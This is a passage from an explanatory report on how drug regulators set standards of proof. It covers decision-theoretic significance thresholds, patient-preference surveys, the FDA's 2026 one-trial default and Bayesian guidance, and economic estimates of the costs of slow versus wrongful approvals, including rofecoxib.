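Lowering the prior from 50% to 10% multiplies the odds against the drug working by nine, which adds ln(9)/θ to the critical value. For the pancreatic cancer trial, the critical value rises from 0.60 to 1.37, and the best α falls from about 28% to about 8.5%. If the regulator can also change the trial's size, the best design has almost 1,700 patients per group and an α just under 4%. With a prior of about 5%, the conventional α of 2.5% would be right even for pancreatic cancer.

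If trial sizes stay the same, the 10% prior reduces the number of diseases with a best α above 2.5% from 20 of the 25 to seven. The seven include cirrhosis and cancers of the pancreas, liver, lung and brain. Changing the prior affects the ranking of the diseases much less than it affects their thresholds.

A regulator who overestimated the prior could approve many useless drugs. Suppose 1,000 pancreatic cancer drugs entered trials, only 100 worked, and the regulator used the threshold calculated for a 50% prior. About 99 working drugs and 250 useless ones would pass. A more lenient threshold might also lead companies to test more drugs that don't work, which would lower the prior.

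Montazerhodjat and Lo do not regard a 50% prior as a good permanent choice. They note that the FDA sees confidential information about many companies' drugs and could use it to set better priors. In their example, raising the prior for pancreatic cancer to 60% raises the best α to 51.2%. Most of this increase comes from using a smaller trial, with about 700 patients per group. At the original trial size, the best α would be about 33%. With an α above 50%, a drug could pass even if the patients who took it did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

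### What counts as harm

The side-effect value of 0.07 is an average over people whom medical treatment has harmed, but the model applies it to everyone who takes a useless drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume, as a worst case, that every useless drug has side effects. The value is probably too high for a drug that harms few of its users, and it may be too low for a highly toxic cancer drug.

The choice of side-effect cost matters most for the diseases where the usual α appears too lenient. If the cost were 0.02 instead of 0.07, the best α for the prostate cancer trial would be 2.5%, the conventional level. If it were zero, approving a useless drug would do no harm in this model, so the regulator should approve every drug without a trial. The paper suggests using results from earlier trials to estimate the side effects of each drug separately.

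The figure for missed cures has a similar weakness, which pushes the threshold in the other direction. Montazerhodjat and Lo set c₂ equal to the severity of the disease, which treats the loss of a working drug as the loss of a complete cure for every patient. But the drug in their trial improves the average outcome by only an eighth of the spread between patients. If a working drug for pancreatic cancer removed a tenth of the disease's burden, c₂ would be 0.071, and the best α for the same trial would be about 8%. If the drug also had only a 10% prior chance of working, the best α would be about 1.5%, stricter than the FDA's usual level. Recalculating the best trial size under these assumptions hardly changes the 1.5% figure.

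The severity formula also averages over very different patients. Prostate cancer has a low severity because most men with it are not close to death, but a company may be testing a drug for men whose cancer has spread. That drug should face a more lenient threshold than 1.2% by the model's logic. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that many cancers are collections of different diseases, for which separate figures did not yet exist. The formula also counts each death as 1, the same as one year of complete disability, however long the patient would otherwise have lived.

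A real drug's effect can also fall anywhere in a range, and Grieve extends the calculation to cover this, using the restless legs trial with 64 patients per group. Before the trial, the drug's expected effect is 4 points on the symptom scale, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so there is a 31% chance that the drug is useless or harmful. The calculation treats approving such a drug as three times as bad as rejecting a beneficial one. The best α is then 27.5%, compared with 3.6% when the effect is either 0 or exactly 4 points.

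The difference is large because most of the bad drugs in the second calculation make patients clearly worse and would fail almost any test. A lenient threshold lets few of them through but approves many drugs with small benefits that a stricter one would reject. The resulting rule is to approve a drug with at least a 75% chance of being better than the placebo. In this trial, a drug would need to beat the placebo by only about 0.8 points, although a worthwhile improvement is 4 points.

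Grieve's calculation assigns the same loss to missing a tiny benefit as to missing a large one, which partly explains why the threshold is so lenient. A better calculation would increase the loss with the size of the effect, as Wald's theory allows, and would include the side effects of drugs that work.

### Asking patients about risks and benefits

Disease statistics can't show how much risk a patient would accept for a longer or more active life. Lo and other researchers have therefore replaced them with surveys of patients, mostly in studies of medical devices. *Patient-centered clinical trials* (Chaudhuri, Ho and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to weight-loss devices, and *Use of Bayesian decision analysis in the design of patient-centered clinical trials* (Ben Chaouch, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to devices for kidney failure.

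For the heart failure survey, reported in *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Preferences for Heart Failure Devices* (2022), Reed, Yang and colleagues ran a *discrete-choice experiment*, in which people repeatedly choose between hypothetical options. They recruited patients from a national web panel and an academic medical centre. Each patient answered eight questions, choosing each time between two implantable devices and no device.

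Patients were to imagine that, without a device, they would live three years with marked limits on physical activity, then two years with worse symptoms, and then die. A device could add a year with marked limits, a year with milder limits, or both. It could also carry up to a 15% risk of death within 30 days and up to a 40% risk of complications. Researchers then estimate how much each feature contributes to patients' choices. For example, if patients accept a certain risk of death about half the time in exchange for an extra year, the year is worth roughly that risk to them.

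*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) uses these values to calculate the harm from each error. Its hypothetical device raises the risk of death within 30 days by half a percentage point and the risk of complications by ten percentage points. If the device works, it also gives patients an extra year with marked limits on activity. Approving a useless device exposes patients to the risks with no benefit. The harm from rejecting a working one is the value patients put on the extra year minus the value they put on avoiding the risks. The first error is 3.52 times as bad as the second.

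Chaudhuri and colleagues kept a 50% prior and fixed the trial at 600 patients per group, enough for about 80% power at an α of 2.5%. θ is then 2.80, so the critical value is 1.40 + ln(3.52)/2.80, or 1.85. This critical value gives their best α, 3.2%, and raises the power to 83.2%. With a 10% prior, the same calculation would give an α of about 0.4%.

The result is close to the convention, but it is sensitive to the features of the device:

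| Change to the device | Best α |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| No added risk of death | 4.5% |
| Added risk of death of 1 point instead of 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Added risk of complications of 5 points instead of 10 | 7.7% |
| Added risk of complications of 15 points | Reject without a trial |
| Benefit of 0.8 years instead of 1 | 0.4% |
| Benefit of 0.7 years | Reject without a trial |

The threshold moves so much because patients valued the extra year only about 28% more than they disliked the risks, so a slightly worse device wouldn't be worth having even if it worked. Montazerhodjat and Lo's model can't produce this result because it assumes that working drugs have no side effects.

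The best α also depends on how much risk patients will tolerate. It was 9.4% for a more risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a cardiac device. More cautious patients would not want the device even if it worked, so for them the best decision was to reject it without a trial. Chaudhuri, Ben Chaouch and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for brain-stimulation implants in Parkinson's disease. The best α was between 4.0% and 10.0% for patients who already had an implant and between 0.2% and 4.4% for those who did not. In both groups, it was higher for patients with more severe symptoms.

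No single threshold can suit all of these patients. Averaging their preferences may not be right either, because approval doesn't force anyone to accept an implant. Cautious heart patients would presumably decline the device whether or not it worked, which may justify giving more weight to the people who would use it. The heart failure study instead assumes that both errors affect about the same number of patients. People who already have an implant are an imperfect guide too, because they were willing to accept one.

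The survey also may not have measured accurately what patients want. *Guidance or Misdirection?* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026) examined a practice question from the heart failure survey in which both devices carried risks and offered no benefit. Of 626 patients, 340 (54%) chose a device anyway. In similar surveys, 10% to 20% of people typically choose an option that is worse in every respect. The researchers told half of the 340 that the device had risks and no benefit, and let them answer again. 71% of them still chose a device.

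Some of them may have misunderstood. Three of six people in pretest interviews made the same choice and, when asked about it, said it was a mistake. Others may have wanted to do something about their illness instead of nothing. In later questions, patients who had received the explanation chose "no device" more often, and their choices became less consistent. Genie and colleagues do not regard this as a reason to reject such surveys in general, and other research has found that well-designed ones predict behaviour reasonably well.

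Even modest errors in the survey can change the best approval threshold, though. The smallest nonzero risk of death in the questions was 2%, so the value of avoiding a 0.5% risk is interpolated. If the survey overstated the value of the extra year by about a tenth, the best α would be 2.0% instead of 3.2%, and if it overstated it by about a third, the regulator should reject the device without a trial. Device manufacturers and the FDA funded the heart failure analysis, and employees of both helped write it, so an independent survey would be a useful check. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that panels of patients and other interested groups could help regulators set the costs. Montazerhodjat and Lo had proposed a similar board, but only to advise, so that no group could manipulate the threshold.

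## The standard of proof at the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA usually limits the chance of a false finding of benefit to 2.5%, rather than calculating a separate threshold for each disease as Montazerhodjat and Lo's model would. In almost all conventional trials meant to support an approval, this limit covers all of the primary and secondary outcomes together, according to the agency's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A company that tested a useless drug on five unrelated outcomes at 2.5% each would have about a 12% chance of at least one false success, so it must use a stricter level for each outcome or test them in a fixed order. The larger changes in the FDA's standard have been in how many trials a drug must pass.

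### From two trials to one

Before 1962, a US company had to show only that a new drug was safe. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year also required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations that the drug works. Regulators and companies generally took this to mean two trials, according to the notice for the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the latest draft guidance on the subject. In 1997, Congress said that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" could also be enough. The FDA published examples of such evidence in 1998, and in 2019 it drafted further advice for rare diseases and diseases without an effective treatment.

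The two-trial rule was already weak in practice by 2020. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the US market that year had only one pivotal trial, according to an analysis cited by BioPharma Dive, a trade news site. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug was one. Kaplan catalogued 6,763 studies of drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, far too many for all of them to be pivotal trials, so his study counts are only a rough guide to the number of pivotal trials. He warns that the decline in studies per drug raises concerns about the strength of the evidence for safety and effectiveness.

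### What a second trial buys

A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at an α of 2.5%. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. A working drug also has to pass twice, so if each trial has 90% power, its chance falls from 90% to 81%. For the 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work, the rules compare as follows, before anyone counts confirmatory evidence:

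| Rule | Useless drugs that pass (of 900) | Working drugs that pass (of 100) | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 22.5 | 90 | 20% |
| Two trials, both successful | 0.6 | 81 | 0.7% |
| Two successes in three trials | 1.7 | 97 | 1.7% |
| One trial with twice the patients and an α of 1 in 1,600 | 0.6 | 91 | 0.6% |

The second trial rejects 22 useless drugs and nine working ones. These figures justify requiring it unless rejecting a working drug is more than about 2.4 times as bad as approving a useless one. If half of the candidates worked, the second trial would reject only 12 useless drugs and 45 working ones, so approving a useless drug would have to be about 3.7 times as bad as rejecting a working one to justify the trial. Neither calculation includes the delay or the cost of the extra trial, both of which count against requiring it.

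If a company could run another trial after a failure and the FDA counted only the successes, a useless drug's chance of approval would be about three times the 1 in 1,600 figure, as the third row of the table shows. Reviewers who see all the trials can allow for the failure, and the two-trial calculation is based on the assumption that they do.

The last row is less favourable to the two-trial rule. A single large trial can give the same protection against chance findings and reject fewer working drugs, because it pools all the patients instead of requiring a significant result from each half. To approve 90% of working drugs, a two-trial rule needs about 2.5 times as many patients in total as one conventional trial, while a single trial with an α of 1 in 1,600 needs about 1.9 times as many.

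The better argument for a second trial is that flaws in a trial, as well as chance, can produce false results. Patients may guess which treatment they are receiving, or a clinic may fabricate data. Suppose that such a flaw makes a useless drug look effective in one trial out of 100. A useless drug then has about a 1 in 94 chance of passing the single large trial, however many patients that trial enrols. Its chance of passing two ordinary trials is about 1 in 830 if flaws occur in them independently. If a flaw in one trial always occurs in the other too, for instance because both use the same misleading outcome measure, the chance is again about 1 in 94. A second trial therefore protects most against false results when different people run it in a different way.

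The same reasoning applies to accidents that spoil a trial. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 2026 column for trial supply managers, supposes a 4% chance that a problem such as badly stored drugs ruins a trial's data. With two independent trials, the chance that both are ruined is 0.16%. A company with one trial has a 4% chance of ending up with no sound pivotal data, and a working drug could be lost or delayed.

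### The announcement of a one-trial default

In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who led its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default basis for approval. They said the FDA might still ask for two trials in some cases. The law, which had allowed approvals on this basis since 1997, did not change.

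Makary and Prasad accepted the statistical case for two trials, acknowledging that a company with a useless drug "must be lucky twice", as BioPharma Dive reports. But they argued that reviewers in 2026 have other ways to gain confidence in a drug, including a better understanding of its biology, and that two trials should be only one of several considerations. They also thought that an official default matters even when exceptions are common, because it shapes people's expectations. Eyes On Eyecare's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026) adds that they wanted to end manufacturers' confusion about when the FDA would accept one trial.

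Their last argument was that cheaper development might remove a common justification for high drug prices. This argument is weaker, because a company with a patent does not have to pass on its savings. Cheaper trials could still lead companies to develop drugs that would otherwise not have been worth testing. Some would be cures that the old standard would have missed, and others would be useless drugs that add to the number of wrongful approvals.

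The policy was controversial within the FDA, and BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that it pushed out at least one senior official. In September 2026, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader. The European agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are "exceptionally compelling" and the statistical evidence is considerably stronger than the usual 5% level. The two agencies therefore disagree mainly about how convincing a single trial has to be.

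Investors expected the change to matter most outside cancer and rare diseases, where approvals on one trial were already common. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies said eye disease, psychiatry, immunology and cardiology could benefit. These fields include common conditions that already have treatments. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, a lenient threshold is justified mainly for severe diseases, so the model gives less support to the policy in some of the fields the policy changes most.

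### Whether the default will last

Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, and Prasad also left. In *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, a law firm's analysis from June, Turow (2026) pointed out that they had announced the default in a two-page article without formal guidance, so their successors could easily reverse it. Turow also thought the FDA had never made clear when it would still expect two trials.

On 24 June, the FDA backed the policy more formally by publishing the revised draft guidance on substantial evidence. The draft describes how companies in all disease areas can rely on one rigorous trial with confirmatory evidence. The FDA removed an earlier discussion of when one trial could be the legal and scientific equivalent of two, to avoid suggesting that a large trial might be enough without any confirmation. The draft keeps a provision for "regulatory flexibility" in critical settings, where the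 FDA says somewhat greater uncertainty may be warranted when balanced against the risk of rejecting or delaying an effective therapy. This is the expected-cost argument, but the draft gives no figures for the harm from either kind of error.

Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner after Makary, said in July that some of the articles by Makary and Prasad were not FDA policy. According to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, he named articles on cell therapies for cancer and treatments for extremely rare diseases, but not the one on pivotal trials. Comments on the draft guidance closed on 22 September. The guidance was still a draft in early December, and even a final version would not bind the FDA.

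The agency has since changed leaders again. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that Brenner is taking over from Diamantas, after the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post in November. Some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term. This makes it risky for a company planning a trial lasting several years to rely on the one-trial default. Turow advises companies to get the FDA's agreement to their plans in a formal meeting.

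### What confirmatory evidence has to add

Confirmatory evidence can fully replace a second trial only if it separates working drugs from useless ones as well as that trial would. A working drug is 36 times as likely as a useless one to pass a trial with 90% power and an α of 2.5%. If 10% of tested drugs work, passing one trial raises the odds that a drug works from 1:9 to 4:1, and passing a second raises them to 144:1.

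To match this, the FDA would have to require evidence that companies could produce for 90% of the working drugs that passed the first trial but only 2.5% of the useless ones. If companies could produce it for the same 90% of working drugs but for 18% of the useless ones, the FDA would approve 81 working drugs, as with two trials, and four useless ones. The false discovery rate would be about 5%, well below the 20% for one trial but about seven times the rate for two.

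In 2023, the FDA described seven kinds of confirmatory evidence: results in a related disease, evidence of how the drug acts in the body, animal studies, results for similar drugs, data on how the disease progresses without treatment, data from ordinary medical care, and results from patients who received the drug outside a trial before its approval. Some of these probably add less than they seem to. A company usually has animal results and a theory of how the drug works before it pays for a pivotal trial. If all 1,000 candidates reached pivotal trials with good animal results, the 10% base rate already reflects those results, and counting them again as confirmation would exaggerate the chance that a drug works. A successful trial in a related disease adds more, because most ineffective drugs wouldn't have one.

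The strength of the pivotal trial also matters. Under the FDA's June draft, a company can combine a trial with a source of strong confirmatory evidence, or combine a "highly persuasive" trial with evidence from early-phase studies. CITI Program, which provides research training, stresses that a single trial is not automatically sufficient under the draft.

The likelihood ratio shows why it makes sense to ask for less confirmation after a stronger result. In a trial with 90% power, a result that only just reaches the one-sided 2.5% level is about three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. If 10% of the drugs tested work, a drug with this result has only a 25% chance of working. Two such results would raise the chance to 50%. A typical result for a working drug in the same trial has a one-sided p-value of about 0.0006, and that single result would raise the chance to about 95%.

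A single trial with a p-value of about 0.01 is as convincing as two trials that barely pass, as long as the trials have no hidden flaws. The number of successful trials is therefore a crude measure of evidence. A one-trial standard that required a p-value well below 0.025 would lose much less protection than the 20% figure suggests, but it would also reject more drugs that work unless companies ran larger trials.

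### Approving early and checking later

The FDA has another way to accept more uncertainty, called *accelerated approval*. Since 1992, it has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the company does not. Most accelerated approvals have been for cancer, rare diseases and other conditions without good treatments.

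Approving a drug on the condition that it can be withdrawn later can reduce the harm from a wrongful approval by limiting how long it lasts. Suppose that a confirmatory trial takes four years, that patients would otherwise use the drug for 20 years, and that a year of taking a useless drug does as much harm as a year without a working one. A regulator who grants permanent approval now risks 20 years of harm if the drug is useless, while one who waits for the trial risks four years of harm if the drug works. Permanent approval is therefore justified only if the drug has at least an 83% chance of working (20 ÷ 24). If the regulator can approve the drug now and withdraw it after four years if the trial fails, either mistake causes four years of harm, and a 50% chance is enough.

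The argument depends on the company finishing the trial on time. Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. If the confirmatory trial took eight years after an early approval but four without one, the drug would need a 67% chance of working to justify early approval. Congress responded in 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

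Surrogate endpoints also introduce an error that α does not measure. A drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. Suppose a drug that has passed one trial has an 80% chance of having a real effect on the surrogate, as in the one-trial example, and 60% of such effects benefit patients. The drug then has a 48% chance of helping patients, just below the 50% cut-off. Enrolling more patients in the first trial could raise the 80% but not the 60%, which depends on what researchers know about the disease.

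Under Makary and Prasad's one-trial default, as under accelerated approval, the FDA plans to collect more data after drugs reach the market. Such data can reveal rare side effects that no pivotal trial would be large enough to detect. They are less reliable than a randomised confirmatory trial for finding out whether a drug works, because without randomisation the patients who take it may differ from those who don't.

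### Three ways to set a Bayesian threshold

The January 2026 draft on Bayesian methods would let some companies depart from the 2.5% level. In a Bayesian trial, statisticians start with a *prior distribution*, which describes what people believed about the drug's effect before the trial, and combine it with the results to obtain a *posterior distribution*. The FDA has already accepted this kind of evidence for Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections that it approved in 2022. The main analysis combined data from a phase 3 trial with data from an earlier one.

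A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*

Here *d* is the drug's true effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and *c* is the required probability. In the draft, the FDA describes three ways to choose *a* and *c*.

The most conservative option is *calibration to the Type I error rate*. In a trial meant to show that the drug is better than the alternative, statisticians set *a* to zero, then choose *c* so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of success. In a simple trial where the prior contains no information, *c* is 97.5%, and the rule approves the same drugs as the conventional test. Calibration is more useful for complicated trials that can stop early or change course, because Bayesian methods make these easier to design.

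The second approach is to read the posterior probability directly. If the probability that the drug works is 98%, the probability that it doesn't is 2%, and the company and the FDA can agree in advance whether that risk is acceptable. This approach uses a prior that reflects real evidence, and the result depends heavily on that prior. With the 1,000 candidate drugs, a 10% prior and the usual trials, about 40 of the 100 working drugs and almost no useless ones would meet a 98% requirement. With a 50% prior, about two-thirds of working drugs would meet it. The 98% requirement is far stricter here than a significance level of 2%, though the two may sound similar.

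The last approach bases the criterion on benefits and risks. In the simplest version, the FDA would raise *a* until the benefit was large enough to outweigh the drug's side effects. In a fuller version, statisticians would minimise the expected loss, as Montazerhodjat and Lo do, counting the harm of "not approving an effective drug" and of approving an ineffective one. The losses can reflect how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

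The FDA suggests the expected-loss method only as an option for companies. It gives no figures for either loss and does not say who should supply them.

Statisticians disagree most about calibration. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, welcomes the draft as a landmark but says the effects of calibrating a Bayesian rule to the conventional error rate are unclear. Ji cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that combining the two causes confusion and, like Arjas and Gasbarra, thinks decision-makers need the probability that a drug works given its trial results.

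Harrell's objection is strongest when there is good earlier evidence about a drug. In a simple trial, any sensible Bayesian rule amounts to a cut-off on the new trial's result, whatever the prior. Only one cut-off gives an error rate of exactly 2.5%, so calibrating the rule to that rate cancels the effect of the earlier evidence, and a company with ten years of encouraging data would face the same threshold as a company with none.

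The case for calibration is that it protects the FDA from a prior that is too optimistic. Because the company proposes the prior and profits if the drug passes, the FDA wants companies to justify their priors before the trial and to simulate what would happen if the new results conflicted with them. The agency also notes that it can help to decide how to use earlier trials before anyone involved has seen their results. These checks should catch an obviously biased prior, but they can't settle an honest disagreement about how promising a drug is.

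The draft also allows for sceptical priors, which make approval harder. The FDA's example is a drug closely related to others that have repeatedly failed. A sceptical prior accounts for the low success rate of such drugs, whereas the conventional 2.5% level does not. The FDA acknowledges that companies have not usually used such priors. They have little reason to, so sceptical priors will probably remain rare unless the FDA asks for them.

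A company can skip calibration only if the FDA agrees. For trials without calibration, the FDA suggests simulating the "probability of a correct decision", the share of successful trials in which the drug really worked, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026).

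## Measured costs of slow approval and of wrongful approval

Economists have tried since the 1970s to estimate the harm from wrongful approvals and from missed cures. Much of their evidence comes from two acts of Congress, one in 1962 that made approval slower and harder to get, and one in 1992 that made it faster.

### The fall in new drugs after 1962

In the United States, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 each year from 1963 to 1970. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) examined how much of this decline the 1962 amendments had caused and whether consumers had gained from it.

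Peltzman first estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 amendments. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market, so he predicted each year's new drugs from recent prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model explained 80% of the variation in new drugs over the 15 years up to 1962. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies actually introduced. Peltzman concluded that the amendments had caused the entire fall.

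He then valued the missing drugs by their *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. The new drugs introduced in a single year produced about $51.9 million of surplus annually before the amendments and $9.9 million afterwards. Because patients use a drug for many years, Peltzman treated the $42 million difference as permanent, which gave it a present value of $420 million at a discount rate of 10%.

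He subtracted from this the money that consumers no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a drug that didn't work. But the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 kept their market share for at least four years, so he estimated the waste at only $0.4 million in the first year. His final estimate was a net loss of $330 million to $400 million for each year of the law, equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on prescriptions.

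This method relies on doctors learning from experience which drugs work. In Grieve's restless legs example, a trial needs about 84 patients per group to detect a worthwhile drug reliably. Few doctors treat that many patients with one new drug, and doctors in ordinary practice have no randomised control group. The National Academy of Sciences was reviewing older drugs when Peltzman wrote, and by 1984 the FDA had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective. Many of the ineffective products were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman left out of his main estimate. The review still suggests that useless products could sell for years.

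Peltzman also checked his result against the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. He classed 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960 to 1962 as possibly ineffective or no better value than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. The share of doubtful drugs halved, but the p-value was 0.067 and Peltzman did not treat this as evidence of improvement. He calculated, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the reduction in waste was worth at most $139 million for each year's drugs. By that estimate, the law still cost consumers more than it saved them unless other causes explain at least two-thirds of the lost surplus. The paper doesn't cover safety, so the comparison leaves out any deaths and injuries that the amendments prevented.

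Other causes probably explain some of the fall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model could not explain. Companies might have already made the easier discoveries, and better safety science might have made testing more expensive. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had also made doctors and companies wary of new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

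The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. Peltzman's model accounts for that fall and predicts a recovery, which never came. But the model was fitted to only 15 years of data, so it is weak evidence that the number would have recovered without the amendments.

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison because it did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. The number of new drugs fell there too, which suggests that regulation was not the only cause. But the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell further in the United States. Sales figures cast doubt on the FDA commissioner's 1974 argument that the supply of important drugs was stable and only marginal ones had disappeared. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced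 between 1967 and 1971 made up only 5.5%.

### The delay in blood-pressure drugs

The FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain, according to a 1979 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The FDA also approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975, both long after other countries did. High blood pressure causes strokes and heart attacks, so the delay in approving drugs for it very probably led to deaths.

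Nobody has a firm estimate of how many Americans died because newer drugs were approved late. The approval dates are on record, but the number of deaths depends on how many people would have taken the newer drugs and how much better these were than the drugs they already had. Suppose a million people would have switched. If the newer drugs prevented one more death a year than the older drugs for every 1,000 patients, a ten-year delay caused 10,000 deaths. If they prevented one more for every 10,000 patients, it caused 1,000.

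It is unclear how much the FDA's approval of more drugs contributed to the fall in American stroke deaths after 1973, because a national education programme on high blood pressure began at about the same time. Delay also protected some patients from practolol, a heart drug that British doctors prescribed in the early 1970s but the FDA had never approved. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining.

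### Faster reviews after 1992

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and the agency commits to deciding most applications by a deadline, originally 12 months for ordinary drugs and six months for important ones. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) compared the value of getting drugs sooner with the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

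Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews were worth $14 billion to $31 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, that equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), put the lower figure at 180,000. In both versions, they estimated that withdrawn drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. They called this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the law and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

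The life-years lost in this comparison are an estimate of actual deaths, but the life-years gained are converted from sums of money, including $7 billion to $11 billion in company profit. The patients' share, $7 billion to $20 billion, is equivalent to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. These figures also depend on the conversion rate. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, and the higher figure implies a value of about $300,000 per life-year. At that value, the whole gain is equivalent to only 47,000 to 103,000 life-years.

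Faster approval is easier to justify in an emergency. According to *Peltzman Revisited*, an update of Peltzman's work, the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". That result is weak evidence for speeding up the approval of ordinary drugs, because few of them could prevent so many deaths within months.

### Rofecoxib and the upper bound

The upper bound of 56,000 life-years is almost certainly too low because it undercounts deaths from the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved the drug in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to it, using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. Most people who have a heart attack while taking a painkiller never report it as a side effect,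 and the FDA warns against using these reports to calculate how often a drug causes harm.

David Graham, a drug-safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues produced a much higher estimate in 2005. They studied patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, and used national prescription numbers to estimate that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. At the national fatality rate of 44%, the drug would have killed 39,000 to 62,000 people, or 24,000 to 38,000 at the 27% rate found among the Kaiser patients.

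Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that the deaths attributed to rofecoxib were "not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model. Nobody can identify the victims, because heart attacks are common and most of the patients who had one might have had it without the drug. But the same is true of any drug that makes a common disease more common. The trial gives good evidence that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, but the number of deaths is uncertain by a factor of at least two and a half.

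Philipson and colleagues assumed that each fatal heart attack cost 16.2 years of life. Applying this to Graham's estimates gives the following comparison:

| | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Gain from faster reviews, at $100,000 per life-year | 140,000–310,000 |
| Patients' share of that gain | 70,000–200,000 |
| Gain from faster reviews, at $300,000 per life-year | 47,000–103,000 |
| Loss from all withdrawn drugs, based on reports to the FDA | up to 56,000 |
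| Loss from rofecoxib alone, if 27% of cases were fatal | 386,000–615,000 |
| Loss from rofecoxib alone, if 44% of cases were fatal | 627,000–998,000 |

On these figures, rofecoxib alone could have cancelled out the whole benefit of faster reviews if the user-fee law caused all of the drug's harm. But the FDA might well have approved rofecoxib without the law. If the law only brought the drug to market a year sooner, it caused about a fifth of the harm, or 77,000 to 200,000 lost life-years. That loss is close enough to the gain from faster reviews that the evidence doesn't show whether the law saved lives overall.

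A lower α would not have kept rofecoxib off the market, because the drug did relieve pain. The FDA would have needed larger or longer trials to find the risk before approval, or better monitoring to find it soon after. In 2007, Congress gave the agency more power to require safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports on a review of 560 drugs, which found no significant change in the overall time to a drug's first safety action, though some types of action came sooner.

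### Approvals just before a deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. Rofecoxib, Rezulin (a diabetes drug that damaged the liver) and Baycol (a cholesterol drug that damaged muscles) were among those approved just before a deadline that later caused serious problems, according to CTV News.

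The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. In July, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, but said the FDA's records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few changes to the data could noticeably alter the result.

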